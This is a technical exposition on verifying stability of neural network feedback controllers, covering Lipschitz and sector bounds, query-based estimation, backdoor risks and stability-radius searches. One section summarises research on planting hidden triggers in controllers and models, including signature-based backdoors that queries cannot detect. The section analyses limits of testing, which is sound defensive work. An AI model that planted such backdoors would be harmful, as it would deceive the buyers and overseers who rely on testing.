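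In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) tested networks closer to the size of a controller, using 1,000 random ReLU networks with 8 inputs and layers of 10, 6 and 3 neurons. On average, the norm of the weight product was 55 percent of the product of norms. The largest slope over all patterns of active and inactive neurons averaged 14 percent of the product of norms, so the norm of the weight product was typically about four times too large. Finding that largest slope requires trying every pattern, and the number of patterns doubles with each neuron.

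The proof that the weight product never exceeds the product of norms covers only two norms, the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum. In the Euclidean norm, the weight product can be larger. For example, the matrix [1 1; −1 1] stretches vectors by √2, but replacing its entries with their absolute values gives a matrix that stretches them by up to 2. The improvement from 6.45 to 3.12 was therefore not guaranteed.

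Pintore and Després also propose a better bound. They write each neuron's slope, which lies between 0 and 1, as ½ + ½z with z between −1 and 1. When they expand the product, the constant halves leave neighbouring weight matrices multiplied directly together, so positive and negative terms can cancel before absolute values are taken. The number of terms in the expansion doubles with each layer. On the random networks, this bound averaged 29 percent of the product of norms. On a six-layer network that approximates x², it was exact, at 1.98, while the weight product gave 7 and the product of norms 2,049. That network repeats a pair of ReLUs whose combined output is a triangle function. If the pair is replaced by one that produces the same triangle with different weights, the weight-product bound grows exponentially with depth instead of linearly.

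The same halving gives a better sector. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, it leads to

½(W(2)W(1) − |W(2)||W(1)|)y ≤ π(y) ≤ ½(W(2)W(1) + |W(2)||W(1)|)y.

The left side is the sum of the negative path products, and the right side is the sum of the positive ones. For the two-neuron controller this gives [−0.4, 0.2], which the bias again does not affect. The lower slope is now exact, with almost no extra computation. The upper slope is still positive because the calculation includes the case where the first neuron is off while the second is on.

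### Why a symmetric sector can't stabilise anything

The sign of the upper slope determines whether the method can be used for unstable plants. As the comparison with the small-gain theorem showed, a symmetric sector can pass the two checks only if A is already Metzler and Hurwitz.

The weight-product bound can therefore show that a network does not destabilise a stable plant, but it cannot show that a network stabilises an unstable one. A different sector test would not help, because a symmetric sector contains the controller u = 0, which leaves an unstable plant unstable. The sector [−0.4, 0.2] has the same limitation because it also contains zero.

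For a tanh network, any sector that holds for every measurement y must contain the slope zero, because the command is bounded and π(y)/y tends to zero as y grows. A more careful calculation can't change this. A ReLU network's command can keep growing with y, as it does for the two-neuron controller, whose global sector is [−0.4, −0.2]. When the controller saturates and the plant is unstable, the only option is to restrict the range of y.

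### Local sectors

In their 2025 paper on local stability, Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues calculate a sector that holds only for measurements up to some limit ȳ. Montazeri and Siami give a cleaner version that allows biases. The calculation goes through the network once, layer by layer:

1. Find an interval for the input of every neuron. If the previous layer's outputs lie in intervals with midpoints m and half-widths r, the next layer's inputs lie within |W|r of Wm + b. A monotone activation such as tanh then maps the ends of each interval to the ends of a new one.
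2. Bound the ratio φ(v)/v on each interval. For tanh on an interval from v1 ≥ 0 to v2, the ratio lies between tanh(v2)/v2 and tanh(v1)/v1, which is 1 if v1 = 0. If the interval contains values of both signs, fall back on |tanh(v)| ≤ |v|.
3. Carry the slopes forward with their signs. Suppose the outputs of a layer satisfy ℓy ≤ ω ≤ uy. Split the next weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻. Then (W⁺ℓ + W⁻u)y ≤ Wω ≤ (W⁺u + W⁻ℓ)y.

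The two slopes at the output layer are the sector. (Both papers also print a closed formula that multiplies the earlier layers in a second time. The dimensions in it don't match, and the recursion already gives the answer.)

The method is exact for a single neuron. With tilts of up to 7 degrees, the pendulum controller's neuron inputs range from 0 to 1.22, and the calculation gives the sector [−3, −2.06].

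The two-neuron controller needs the version with biases, which requires y to be bounded away from zero. Let y lie between 0.5 and 5. The second neuron's bias of −1 then lies between −2y and −0.2y, so its input y − 1 lies between −y and 0.8y. That input can have either sign, so the fallback rule gives the neuron's output the same bounds. The output weights then give an upper slope of −0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.24, which is exact, and a lower slope of −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. The lower slope is too steep only because the fallback rule allows a ReLU to output a negative number. If we use 0 as the lower bound on the neuron's output instead, the lower slope becomes −0.4, which is also exact, and the range can start at y = 0.

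The upper slope is now negative because the method uses the fact that the first neuron is active whenever y is positive. Neither global formula could produce a negative upper slope. In larger networks, the method still loses accuracy when the neurons' contributions cancel, because it treats their slopes as independent even though they all depend on the same y.

### Comparison with interval and CROWN bounds

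Interval propagation alone uses only the first of the three steps. For y between 0 and 5, the two neurons have outputs in [0, 5] and [0, 4], which gives computed bounds of −2 and 0.8 on the command. The true range is −1.2 to 0. The computed range is wider because it includes combinations of outputs that can't occur, such as 0 from the first neuron and 4 from the second.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which bounds a network's output with linear functions of its input. CROWN encloses each activation between two straight lines and works back from the output to the input, choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of the weight that follows. The program bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

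The lines may, however, have offsets. A ReLU whose input v runs from −1 to 4 lies below 0.8(v + 1) and above v. For the second neuron, with v = y − 1, these lines become 0.8y and y − 1, and the command lies between −0.2y − 0.2 and −0.24y. The lower line coincides with the controller for every y ≥ 1. But at y = 0 it allows a command of −0.2, so the band is not a sector and can't be used to prove that the tanks settle at zero. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues avoid this by using only lines through the origin. Their lines fit worse far from the origin. At y = 5, the line −0.4y allows a command of −2, where the controller gives −1.2.

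| Method | Two-neuron controller, y from 0 to 5 | Sector? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight product | −0.6y to 0.6y | yes |
| Paths added by sign | −0.4y to 0.2y | yes |
| Interval propagation | −2 to 0.8 | no |
| CROWN | −0.2y − 0.2 to −0.24y | no |
| Local sector, y from 0.5 | −0.6y to −0.24y | yes |
| Local sector with ReLU ≥ 0 | −0.4y to −0.24y | yes |
| Tight sector | −0.4y to −0.24y | yes |

### From a local sector to a region of attraction

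If a local sector passes the two matrix checks, every motion that keeps y at or below ȳ converges. It remains to find starting states from which y never exceeds ȳ. Here the linear Lyapunov function V = vᵀx helps, because it never increases while the sector holds. Suppose C = [1 1], so that y is the sum of the states, and let vmin and vmax be the smallest and largest entries of v. Then

vmin·y(t) ≤ V(t) ≤ V(0) ≤ vmax·y(0),

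so y stays within the limit if y(0) ≤ (vmin/vmax)·ȳ.

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues state this condition for any C, but it can fail when the sensor gives the states unequal weights. Suppose a full tank drains into an empty one, and the sensor barely responds to the full tank. The measurement starts near zero and rises as the second tank fills, whatever v is. Replacing each vi with vi/ci, where ci is the sensor's weight for that state, corrects the condition.

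Their test plant is unstable without control, with an eigenvalue of about 3.8:

A = [−7 5; 6 1], B = [1; 2], C = [1 1].

The matrix A + γBC is Metzler for γ ≥ −3 and Hurwitz for γ < −37/29 ≈ −1.276, so the admissible sector is [−3, −1.276]. The weight-product bound is useless here. The network was trained on data from a PID controller, which adds terms proportional to the measurement, its integral and its derivative. The proportional gain was −1.25, which would not stabilise the plant by itself.

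As ȳ grows, the network's local sector widens, and its upper slope reaches −1.276 at ȳ = 12.2. Comparing the network's input-output curve with the admissible sector gives the same limit, so the computed upper slope is almost exact for this network. This is only one network with one measurement, which leaves less room for error than the image classifiers do.

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues round vmin/vmax to 0.42 and certify every nonnegative starting state with Cx0 ≤ 5.12. The unrounded ratio is 0.417, which gives 5.08, so the published region is slightly larger than the proof supports.

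The proof also covers more initial states than the paper claims. With v = (0.417, 1), y stays at or below 12.2 from any nonnegative initial state with 0.417x1 + x2 ≤ 5.08. These states form a triangle that includes, for example, (12, 0) and has about 2.4 times the area of the region Cx0 ≤ 5.08.

Using the largest possible ȳ has drawbacks. At a slope of −1.276 the rightmost eigenvalue is about −0.0004, so the sector guarantees only very slow convergence. Real motions can converge faster as y falls, because the sector on a shorter range has a steeper upper slope. A shorter range also leaves more freedom in choosing v. At an upper slope of −1.5, the ratio vmin/vmax can be as high as 0.57, so if the network kept that slope up to y = 9, the certified region would be slightly larger than the one for ȳ = 12.2.

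Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues compare this with two other ways of finding a region of attraction:

| Method | Time | Certified or estimated region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local sector, linear V | 0.0005 s | Cx0 ≤ 5.12 |
| Quadratic V, sampled | 5.45 s | xᵀPx ≤ 32 |
| Quadratic constraints | 1.03 s | an ellipse, the most conservative of the three by their account |

The quadratic-constraint method doesn't assume that the states are nonnegative, so its ellipse also covers starting states with negative entries, for which the linear V gives no guarantee. The size comparison is therefore somewhat biased against this method. The running times differ by a factor of about 2,000.

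The quadratic V gives the largest region. Among nonnegative states, the set xᵀPx ≤ 32 has an area of about 84, compared with 31 for the triangle. They find P from a matrix inequality at the upper slope and then enlarge the ellipse step by step. At each size they sample points on its boundary and compute V' there, using the network itself instead of its sector. They stop when V' is zero or positive at any sampled point.

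This sampling check is not a proof, because V' could be positive between two samples or on an ellipse between two of the sizes tried. The sector bound can't rule this out over the whole final ellipse, which contains states with y up to about 16.1, because the network leaves the admissible sector at y = 12.2. Within that limit the matrix inequality guarantees that V decreases, so the largest ellipse it certifies for nonnegative states is the one that just reaches y = 12.2, at xᵀPx ≈ 18.4. Certifying the rest would require a bound on how much V' can change between neighbouring samples.

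## Estimating the sector from inputs and outputs

Every bound in the last section is computed from the network's weights. A company that buys its controller as a sealed unit may never see them, but it can feed the unit a measurement y and record the command π(y). To estimate the sector directly, it can do this at many points, divide each command by its measurement, and take the smallest and largest ratios as the two slopes. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues similarly plot their network's output at random positive inputs against candidate sector lines, but they get the slopes of those lines from the closed loop.

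The estimated sector can be too narrow but never too wide. The upper slope is the supremum of π(y)/y over all y, so the largest sampled ratio cannot exceed it. For the two-neuron controller, queries between 0 and 2 give ratios from −0.4 to −0.3, with the largest at y = 2. The true upper slope is −0.2, but the ratio does not reach this value over any finite range of queries.

An error in this direction can produce a false proof of stability. For example, suppose a single tank's content grows by itself, with x' = 0.25x + u and y = x. The estimated sector [−0.4, −0.3] passes both matrix checks, since 0.25 − 0.4 and 0.25 − 0.3 are both negative. But for x above 1 the actual loop is x' = 0.05x − 0.2, so the content grows without limit from any start above 4.

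### What a known Lipschitz constant adds

Claiming only a local sector for the range between 0 and 2 would avoid that mistake. It would not deal with the gaps between queries, where a network can do almost anything. Add three neurons to the two-neuron controller:

π5(y) = π(y) + 2000·ReLU(y − 1.499) − 4000·ReLU(y − 1.5) + 2000·ReLU(y − 1.501).

The new neurons add a spike at y = 1.5 that is 2 high and 0.002 wide, and their outputs cancel everywhere else. With this controller, the three tanks no longer drain completely. If each starts with one unit, the draining stops when the measurement falls to about 1.5. At that point the command is about 1.07, and the controller pumps in liquid exactly as fast as the tanks lose it. If the measurement drops slightly further, the command rises steeply and brings the measurement back up. Yet queries at 0.505, 0.515, 0.525 and so on up to 1.995 return the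 same commands as they did without the new neurons.

A Lipschitz constant L rules out such spikes, because it limits how far the command can move between two measurements. Suppose a query at yi gave the ratio ri = π(yi)/yi, and let y be a point at most h away. Then π(y) ≤ π(yi) + L·h. Dividing by y and using π(yi) = ri·yi gives

π(y)/y ≤ ri + (L + |ri|)·h/y.

The last term is the margin that has to be added to the measured ratio. The same margin, subtracted, covers the lower slope.

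For the two-neuron controller, the weight-product bound L = 0.6 is a valid Lipschitz constant, though not the smallest. Dividing the range from 0.5 to 2 into 150 cells of width 0.01 and querying the centre of each gives h = 0.005. The margin is then about 0.01 at the lower end of the range and 0.0023 at the upper end. The certified upper slope for the range is −0.298, close to the true value of −0.3.

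Because of the division by y, the margin for a fixed h grows without limit as y shrinks, so the cells have to shrink in proportion to y. Keeping the margin at 0.01 takes about 115 queries for every factor of ten in y, and no finite number of queries reaches zero. Below the smallest query y0, only the sector [−L, L] is available. This is enough for the three tanks, but not for a plant that needs a negative upper slope. For such a plant, one can prove only that the state settles near the origin. The unknown commands below y0 act like a small constant inflow of at most (L − γ2)·y0, and the final level is proportional to that inflow, provided the lower slope −L passes the Metzler check.

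A bound on the second derivative of π can close the gap. If its absolute value is at most M, the ratio π(y)/y changes at a rate of at most M/2, so a single query at y0 determines the ratio everywhere between 0 and y0 to within M·y0/2. For a tanh network, such an M can be computed from the weights.

An input of zero causes no difficulty for a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every neuron's output by the same number. If the network takes one nonnegative measurement y, then π(y) = π(1)·y, and one query gives the slope exactly. The weight-product formula assumes zero biases, so any such network it covers is a constant gain, and a single query makes the formula's bound unnecessary.

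The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) sorts guarantees from data into statistical ones, those based on Lipschitz continuity, and those that exploit structure. The bias-free case and monotonicity both belong to the structural group. If the command is known never to rise as the measurement rises, the ratio is at most π(a)/b between neighbouring queries a < b. With queries every 0.01 from 0.5 to 2, this bound certifies an upper slope of −0.299 for the two-neuron controller without any Lipschitz constant. But queries alone can't establish that a network is monotone or free of biases, so someone who has seen inside it has to vouch for that.

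### How the number of queries grows

With several measurements, the grid has to fill a box, and each additional measurement multiplies the number of cells by 150. This assumes that L bounds the change in the command relative to the largest change in any one measurement. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the grid has to be even finer. In a ReLU network without biases, only the direction of y matters, so the grid needs one fewer dimension.

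A digital sensor can report only finitely many values. If the controller's only input is one reading from a 12-bit sensor, a tester can try all 4,096 values and doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

| Inputs | Grid, 150 cells per input | Same grid, ReLU without biases | Every reading of 12-bit sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 3.4 million | 22,500 | 69 billion |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10²¹ |

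At a million queries per second, testing the ordinary grid takes a few seconds for three inputs and over four months for six. Making the cells ten times narrower would multiply the six-input time by a million. Testing every combination of sensor readings would take 19 hours for three sensors and about 150 million years for six.

Choosing queries more cleverly can't avoid this growth in the worst case. *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain* (Sharf, 2020) considers any method that chooses each query using all earlier answers and must return an upper bound on the gain that is at most ε too high. The gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size. Suppose the method is run on a system whose output is always zero, and compare a second system whose output has size L times the distance from the input to the nearest of those queries. Both systems have Lipschitz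 constant at most L and give the same answers, so the method returns the same bound for both. But if some input is further from every query than ε/L times its own size, the second system's gain exceeds ε. The bound is therefore either too low for the second system or more than ε too high for the first.

The queries therefore have to cover the whole input set, and their number grows like (L/ε)ⁿ for n input dimensions. Sharf excludes a neighbourhood of zero, for the reason given above. He also shows that, when ε is below L/2, enough queries to estimate the gain to within ε are also enough to approximate the entire system to within 4ε. Estimating the gain therefore takes roughly as much data as approximating the whole controller. This holds for the worst-case Lipschitz system. A particular network may need far fewer queries, but the tester can't tell that from inputs and outputs alone.

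### Learning the gain of a system with memory

Sharf's result belongs to a line of research on dynamical systems, where each query is an entire input signal. Researchers try to find a property of an unknown system, such as its gain, directly from experiments so that they can apply a theorem like the small-gain theorem. In 2016 Montenbruck and Allgöwer derived upper bounds on the gain, and on the cone that contains the system's behaviour, from finitely many densely spaced experiments. A cone is the counterpart of a sector for systems with memory. Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer (2019), in *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties*, call such bounds conservative because the margin for unmeasured signals often kept them from confirming a property the system had.

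For linear systems, a sequence of chosen experiments can replace the dense grid. In each round, the experimenter feeds a signal into the system, reverses the recorded output in time, and feeds in the reversed signal. The second output, also reversed in time and then rescaled, becomes the input for the next round. Over repeated rounds, almost any starting signal converges to the one the system amplifies most, if that signal is unique up to scale. The amplification measured after finitely many rounds is still a lower bound on the gain, as with the sampled ratios, but it converges to the true value.

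Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, test dissipativity using only one recorded trajectory of inputs and states. Dissipativity includes bounded gain and conic sectors as special cases. A system is dissipative if some stored quantity, such as energy, never increases by more than the total "supply", which is a chosen quadratic function of the input and output, summed over time. When the input varies enough, the recorded data span every possible motion of the linear system, and a single matrix inequality in the data determines whether the property holds. With n states and m inputs, guaranteeing enough variation requires an input sequence of at least (m+1)n + m steps. A discrete-time model of the three tanks with one command would need seven. With noisy data, the property has to hold for every linear system that fits the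 data within a known noise bound. The paper applies the method to measurements from a real two-tank water system.

Seven steps are enough only because a linear system's response to any signal is a combination of the responses already recorded. A neural controller's responses don't combine this way, so the method can provide the information a stability test needs about the plant, but not about the controller. Koch and colleagues note that existing approaches for general nonlinear systems need large or even huge amounts of data.

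### Estimating the Lipschitz constant itself

The grid certificate depends entirely on the Lipschitz constant L, which can't be determined from queries alone. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that the constant is a supremum over the whole input space, so samples that leave out part of the space yield only a lower confidence bound. Programs that certify upper bounds, such as LipSDP, need the network's weights. LipSDP solves a matrix inequality that grows with the network's depth. Wang and colleagues describe ECLipsE, a more scalable alternative whose bounds are nearly as tight, and a faster version whose bounds are usually looser. A buyer without the weights has to trust the supplier's value of L.

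Statisticians have tried to get around this with extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of a large random sample behaves. Wood and Zhang proposed a method in 1996 that is still in use. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) adopts it for controllers that have to learn without leaving a safe region. The steps are:

1. Draw n pairs of inputs and record the steepest slope among them.
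2. Repeat this m times to get m such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the maxima.
4. Take that upper end as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

The estimate can lie above every slope in the sample, which makes it better than the plain maximum, but it can also lie below the true constant. On a ReLU network the fit may not make sense. The two-neuron controller has slope −0.4 on the interval from 0 to 1, so with queries between 0 and 2 a quarter of all pairs give exactly 0.4, and almost every batch has the same maximum. The controller with the spike gives the same result unless one of the inputs lands on the spike.

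*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) applied the same theory to image classifiers under the name CLEVER. CLEVER samples gradients near a given image instead of slopes between pairs, so it needs more than input-output queries. The paper found that the 1996 method performed poorly on networks with many inputs. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each input to a nearby level before it enters an ordinary network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER gives a very sensitive network the same estimate as a constant one. A true staircase is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with narrow ramps. Making the ramps narrower reduces the chance that a sample lands on one.

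*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method samples gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so it is likely to escape a region where the gradient is misleading. The paper treats rounding of the inputs as a separate case. The reply is reasonable for networks not designed to fool the test, but Goodfellow's ramps are spread over the entire input space, so random perturbations cannot escape the misleading gradients.

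Sampling methods have since improved, but they still can't supply the upper bound that a stability proof needs. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes CLEVER among the estimation methods. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, by Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), presents a method that concentrates samples where it has already found steep gradients or has sampled too little. Within 60 seconds, it handled networks with 704 neurons, compared with 576 for LipSDP and 192 for LipMIP, which computes the constant exactly. Where the exact value was available, the estimate from 50,000 samples was close to it. On one larger network, LipSDP's upper bound was at least 356 percent higher than the sampled value. LipMIP could not finish on that network, so the true constant could be anywhere between the two. Nazarov and colleagues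 state that their estimate is always a lower bound.

Random sampling also requires more samples as the number of inputs grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows that n random samples fail to give an estimate within a tolerance δ with probability at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2p−1)), where p is the number of inputs and κ is a constant that depends on p. For δ = 0.1, δ^(2p−1) is 0.1 with one input, 10⁻⁵ with three and 10⁻¹¹ with six, so n has to grow to keep the bound small.

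### Most inputs and all inputs

A tester without a Lipschitz constant can still obtain a statistical guarantee. The tester takes N measurements at points drawn independently and uniformly from the operating range and records the largest ratio. The probability that more than a fraction ε of the range has a higher ratio is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, about 13,800 measurements reduce this bound to one in a million. The number is the same for one input as for six, so the method is useful when a controller has too many inputs to test on a grid.

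But the theorem requires the sector condition to hold for all inputs, so it doesn't apply to a controller that satisfies the condition for only 99.9 percent of them. The spike at y = 1.5 takes up exactly 0.1 percent of the range from 0 to 2, so the statistical statement can be true of that controller even though the tanks never empty. The statement also doesn't limit how high the ratio goes on the remaining 0.1 percent. And the measurements in a feedback loop aren't drawn at random. As the tanks drain, they pass through every level until they reach the bad one, where they stop.

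The loop can therefore easily reach the spike when the controller takes a single measurement. With six measurements, a region of the same relative size can lie outside the range of ordinary motion, and the loop may work for years before a disturbance takes it there.

### Networks with hidden triggers

The bad region may also be a backdoor, or Trojan, that an attacker planted. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored control policy as one that imitates a clean policy on ordinary inputs and switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds a Trojan for a wheeled robot, with triggers based on the robot's position, heading and navigation goal. In simulation, the Trojan stayed dormant during normal operation and caused unsafe deviations when triggered.

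A smooth controller can also contain a hidden backdoor. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which deals with control programs for mobile networks, assumes a backdoored policy that is Lipschitz and agrees with the clean one on every state the clean one normally visits. Recordings of normal runs can't expose such a policy. If the controller has few enough inputs for a full grid, a grid with the correct Lipschitz constant could expose it, because the grid also covers states that normal operation never reaches.

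The first construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a check for a valid digital signature to any given classifier. The holder of the secret key can slightly alter any input so that it carries a signature, which changes the output as the holder wishes. The paper proves that, if the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ, using any feasible number of queries. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

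The proof is for classifiers, but the signature check works the same way in front of a controller if the input is large enough to hold a signature. Secure signatures are usually hundreds of bits long. A camera image can easily hold one, but six 12-bit sensors provide only 72 bits per reading. With six sensors, an attacker could still use a password, a single secret reading that triggers the bad command, and a tester would have to search up to 4.7 × 10²¹ readings to find it. A password is cruder than a signature because anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

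Goldwasser and colleagues' second result is that an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the network from a clean one, even given the weights and training data. The result covers only two training methods, random Fourier features and a type of ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it may not apply to a given controller. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard.

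Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on attackers who insert a trigger rule only through the labels of tampered training examples. The training procedure learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The argument doesn't cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, which enter through the random numbers or the weights. It also gives little help to the buyer of a sealed controller, who has no labelled examples of the trigger and can't get them by querying at random if triggers are rare enough.

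## Finding the sector by perturbing the plant

A tester can also leave a sealed controller in its loop and gradually change the plant until the loop fails. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, which also supplied the three-tank plant. The lower the controller's upper slope, the more the plant can change before the loop fails, so the tester can work out the upper slope from the size of the change that caused the failure. For a controller with one measurement and one command, the result can be exact.

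### The stability radius

A perturbation changes the stable plant x' = Ax to x' = (A + DΔE)x. The fixed matrices D and E determine where the perturbation acts, and the matrix Δ determines how strong it is. The stability radius is the size of the smallest Δ for which A + DΔE is no longer Hurwitz.

For the three tanks, let D = Eᵀ = (1, 0, 0)ᵀ, and let Δ be a single number δ. Then only the top-left entry of A changes, from −5 to −5 + δ. This corresponds to pumping extra liquid into tank 1 at a rate of δ for every unit the tank already holds.

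If A is Metzler and Hurwitz and D and E have no negative entries, the radius is

r = 1/‖E A⁻¹ D‖.

Hinrichsen and Plischke (2007), in *Robust stability and transient behaviour of positive linear systems*, credit this formula to a 1996 paper by Son and Hinrichsen. Shafai, Chen and Kothandaraman (1997), in *Explicit formulas for stability radii of nonnegative and Metzlerian matrices*, likewise reduced the problem to a single constant matrix. The matrix's largest singular value gives the stability radius for unstructured perturbations, and its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) gives the stability radius for structured ones. Shafai is also one of the four people who made the 2025 proposal.

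For the tanks, E A⁻¹ D is the top-left entry of A⁻¹, which is −19/45. The radius is therefore 45/19, or about 2.37.

Physically, 19/45 is the total time that a unit of liquid starting in tank 1 spends there, including its returns from the other tanks. During that time the extra pump adds δ·19/45 new units to tank 1, and each of these causes the pump to add more in the same way. If δ·19/45 is below 1, each round of additions is smaller than the last and the tanks still drain.

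*Convex Optimization of the Basic Reproduction Number* (2021) uses the general version of this argument. If H is Metzler and Hurwitz and F has no negative entries, then H + F is Hurwitz exactly when the spectral radius of −FH⁻¹ is below 1. In epidemiology, that spectral radius is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects.

The radius depends heavily on which entries may change. If all nine entries of the tanks' matrix A increase by the same δ, the plant becomes unstable at δ = 0.36.

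### Why real and complex perturbations give the same radius

The definition leaves open whether Δ may contain complex numbers, so there is a real radius and a complex one. The real radius seems more relevant because real plants have real parameters, but the complex radius is easier to calculate because it equals 1 divided by the peak of ‖E(iωI − A)⁻¹D‖ over all frequencies ω. The complex radius is never larger than the real radius, and Hinrichsen and Plischke note that it can be smaller by any factor.

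A spring with weak friction shows the difference:

v'' + 0.2v' + (1 − δ)v = 0.

A real δ destabilises the spring only when it cancels the whole stiffness, at δ = 1. The much smaller complex value δ = 0.2i also destabilises it, because it exactly cancels the friction term, 0.2i·v, at frequency 1. The complex radius is slightly smaller than 0.2, at about 0.199. As the friction approaches zero, so does the complex radius, while the real radius stays at 1.

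The gap between the two radii matters even when every parameter is real. Below the complex radius, the system stays stable even if the perturbation varies with time or depends nonlinearly on the state, but between the two radii such a perturbation may destabilize it. For example, the spring is stable at every constant stiffness within half of its nominal value. But if the stiffness rises and falls by half at twice the natural frequency, the oscillation grows, as a swing's does when a child stands and squats at the right moments.

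Positive systems have no such gap. As the comparison with the small-gain theorem showed, their gain peaks at zero frequency, where the matrix E(iωI − A)⁻¹D is real. The smallest destabilising perturbation is therefore real and constant, so testing constant perturbations also covers time-varying and nonlinear ones of the same size.

The formula for plant perturbations also applies to controllers, because a nonlinear network in the loop can be treated as a perturbation of A. With D = B and E = C, the perturbation BΔC is the effect of a controller u = Δy, and the formula gives 45/63.11 ≈ 0.713, the same limit on the tanks' upper slope as before.

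### The upper slope fixes the radius

Now put a controller from the sector [γ1, γ2] into the loop and perturb the plant as well. If Δ has no negative entries, the argument behind the positive theorem gives

x' ≤ (A + DΔE + Bγ2C)x

for every nonnegative state. The loop is therefore stable as long as the matrix on the right is Hurwitz, which holds whenever

‖Δ‖ < 1/‖E(A + Bγ2C)⁻¹D‖.

No larger bound can hold for the whole sector, because the sector contains the controller u = γ2·y. The lower slope doesn't appear in the formula because the upper slope is the worst case. As a controller's slope γ rises, no entry of −(A + BγC)⁻¹ decreases, so the radius cannot increase.

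The lower slope is still needed for the Metzler check. Only a perturbation with negative entries can make that check fail. In the tanks, the flow from tank 3 to tank 2 has coefficient 1, and a controller with slope −0.4 lowers it to 0.6. A perturbation that lowers it by more than another 0.6 would allow negative contents, whatever the radius formula gives. The perturbation of tank 1 avoids this because it acts on the diagonal.

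For the tanks, the matrix A + δDE + γBC becomes singular when

45 − 63.11γ − 19δ + 7.4γδ = 0.

Solving for δ gives the perturbation that each upper slope guarantees. The earlier calculations produced several upper slopes for the two-neuron controller:

| Origin of the upper slope | Upper slope | Stable for δ below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight product | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.4 | 1.23 |
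| Paths added by sign | 0.2 | 1.85 |
| Tight sector | −0.2 | 2.81 |

Without a controller, the limit is 2.37, so the first three bounds guarantee less than the plant can tolerate by itself, although the controller makes the loop more robust.

### The search

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues use the distance between the guaranteed level and the actual one. Their procedure amounts to the following:

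1. Start with a sector that is known to contain the network, such as one from the weight-product formula, and choose D and E.
2. Calculate the perturbation level that its upper slope guarantees. Below this level the loop needs no testing.
3. Raise the perturbation from there and run the loop at each level until it fails to return to the origin. Record this critical level, δ*.
4. Calculate 1/‖C(A + DΔE)⁻¹B‖ with Δ at the critical level, and take the result as the refined upper slope.

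The last step is the radius formula again, with the two pairs of matrices exchanged. In step 2 the controller's slope is known and the formula gives the size of the plant perturbation. In step 4 the plant perturbation is known and the formula gives the slope. For the tanks, both steps use the same equation in γ and δ, which step 4 solves for γ:

γ*(δ) = (45 − 19δ)/(63.11 − 7.4δ).

This is the constant gain at which the loop with perturbation δ becomes singular. It is 0.713 at δ = 0 and falls as δ grows, because a plant that gains more liquid needs a controller that draws more out.

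Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues describe the network beyond the critical level as falling out of the sector bound. The bound changes with δ while the network stays the same, because the bound is on what the perturbed plant can tolerate. In a plot of π together with the line u = γ*(δ)·y, the line lies well above the graph of π at δ = 0. As δ increases, the line rotates downwards about the origin, and at the critical level it first reaches the graph, possibly only in the limit of large y. Past that level, part of the graph lies above the line.

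### Why the answer can be exact

Usually, a failing test could mean either that the loop is unstable or that the test is too strict. In a positive loop with one measurement and one command, the test cannot be too strict at the critical level, provided the search finds that level correctly.

Let s be the tight upper slope, the supremum of π(y)/y over y > 0, and let Aδ = A + δDE. We assume that the lower slope passes the Metzler check and that liquid in any tank can reach every other tank, either directly or through intermediate tanks.

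If s is below γ*(δ), every ratio π(y)/y is at least a fixed distance below γ*(δ), the matrix Aδ + sBC is Hurwitz, and the positive theorem guarantees exponential stability from every nonnegative state.

Suppose instead that the ratio equals γ*(δ) at some measurement y* > 0. The matrix Aδ + γ*BC is Metzler and its rightmost eigenvalue is zero, so it has an eigenvector w with positive entries such that

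(Aδ + γ*BC)w = 0.

Scale w so that Cw = y*. The network's command at this state is π(y*) = γ*·y*, and therefore

Aδw + Bπ(Cw) = Aδw + γ*BCw = 0.

So w is an equilibrium of the actual loop with the actual network. If the loop starts at w, it stays there and never reaches the origin, so the loop is not globally stable.

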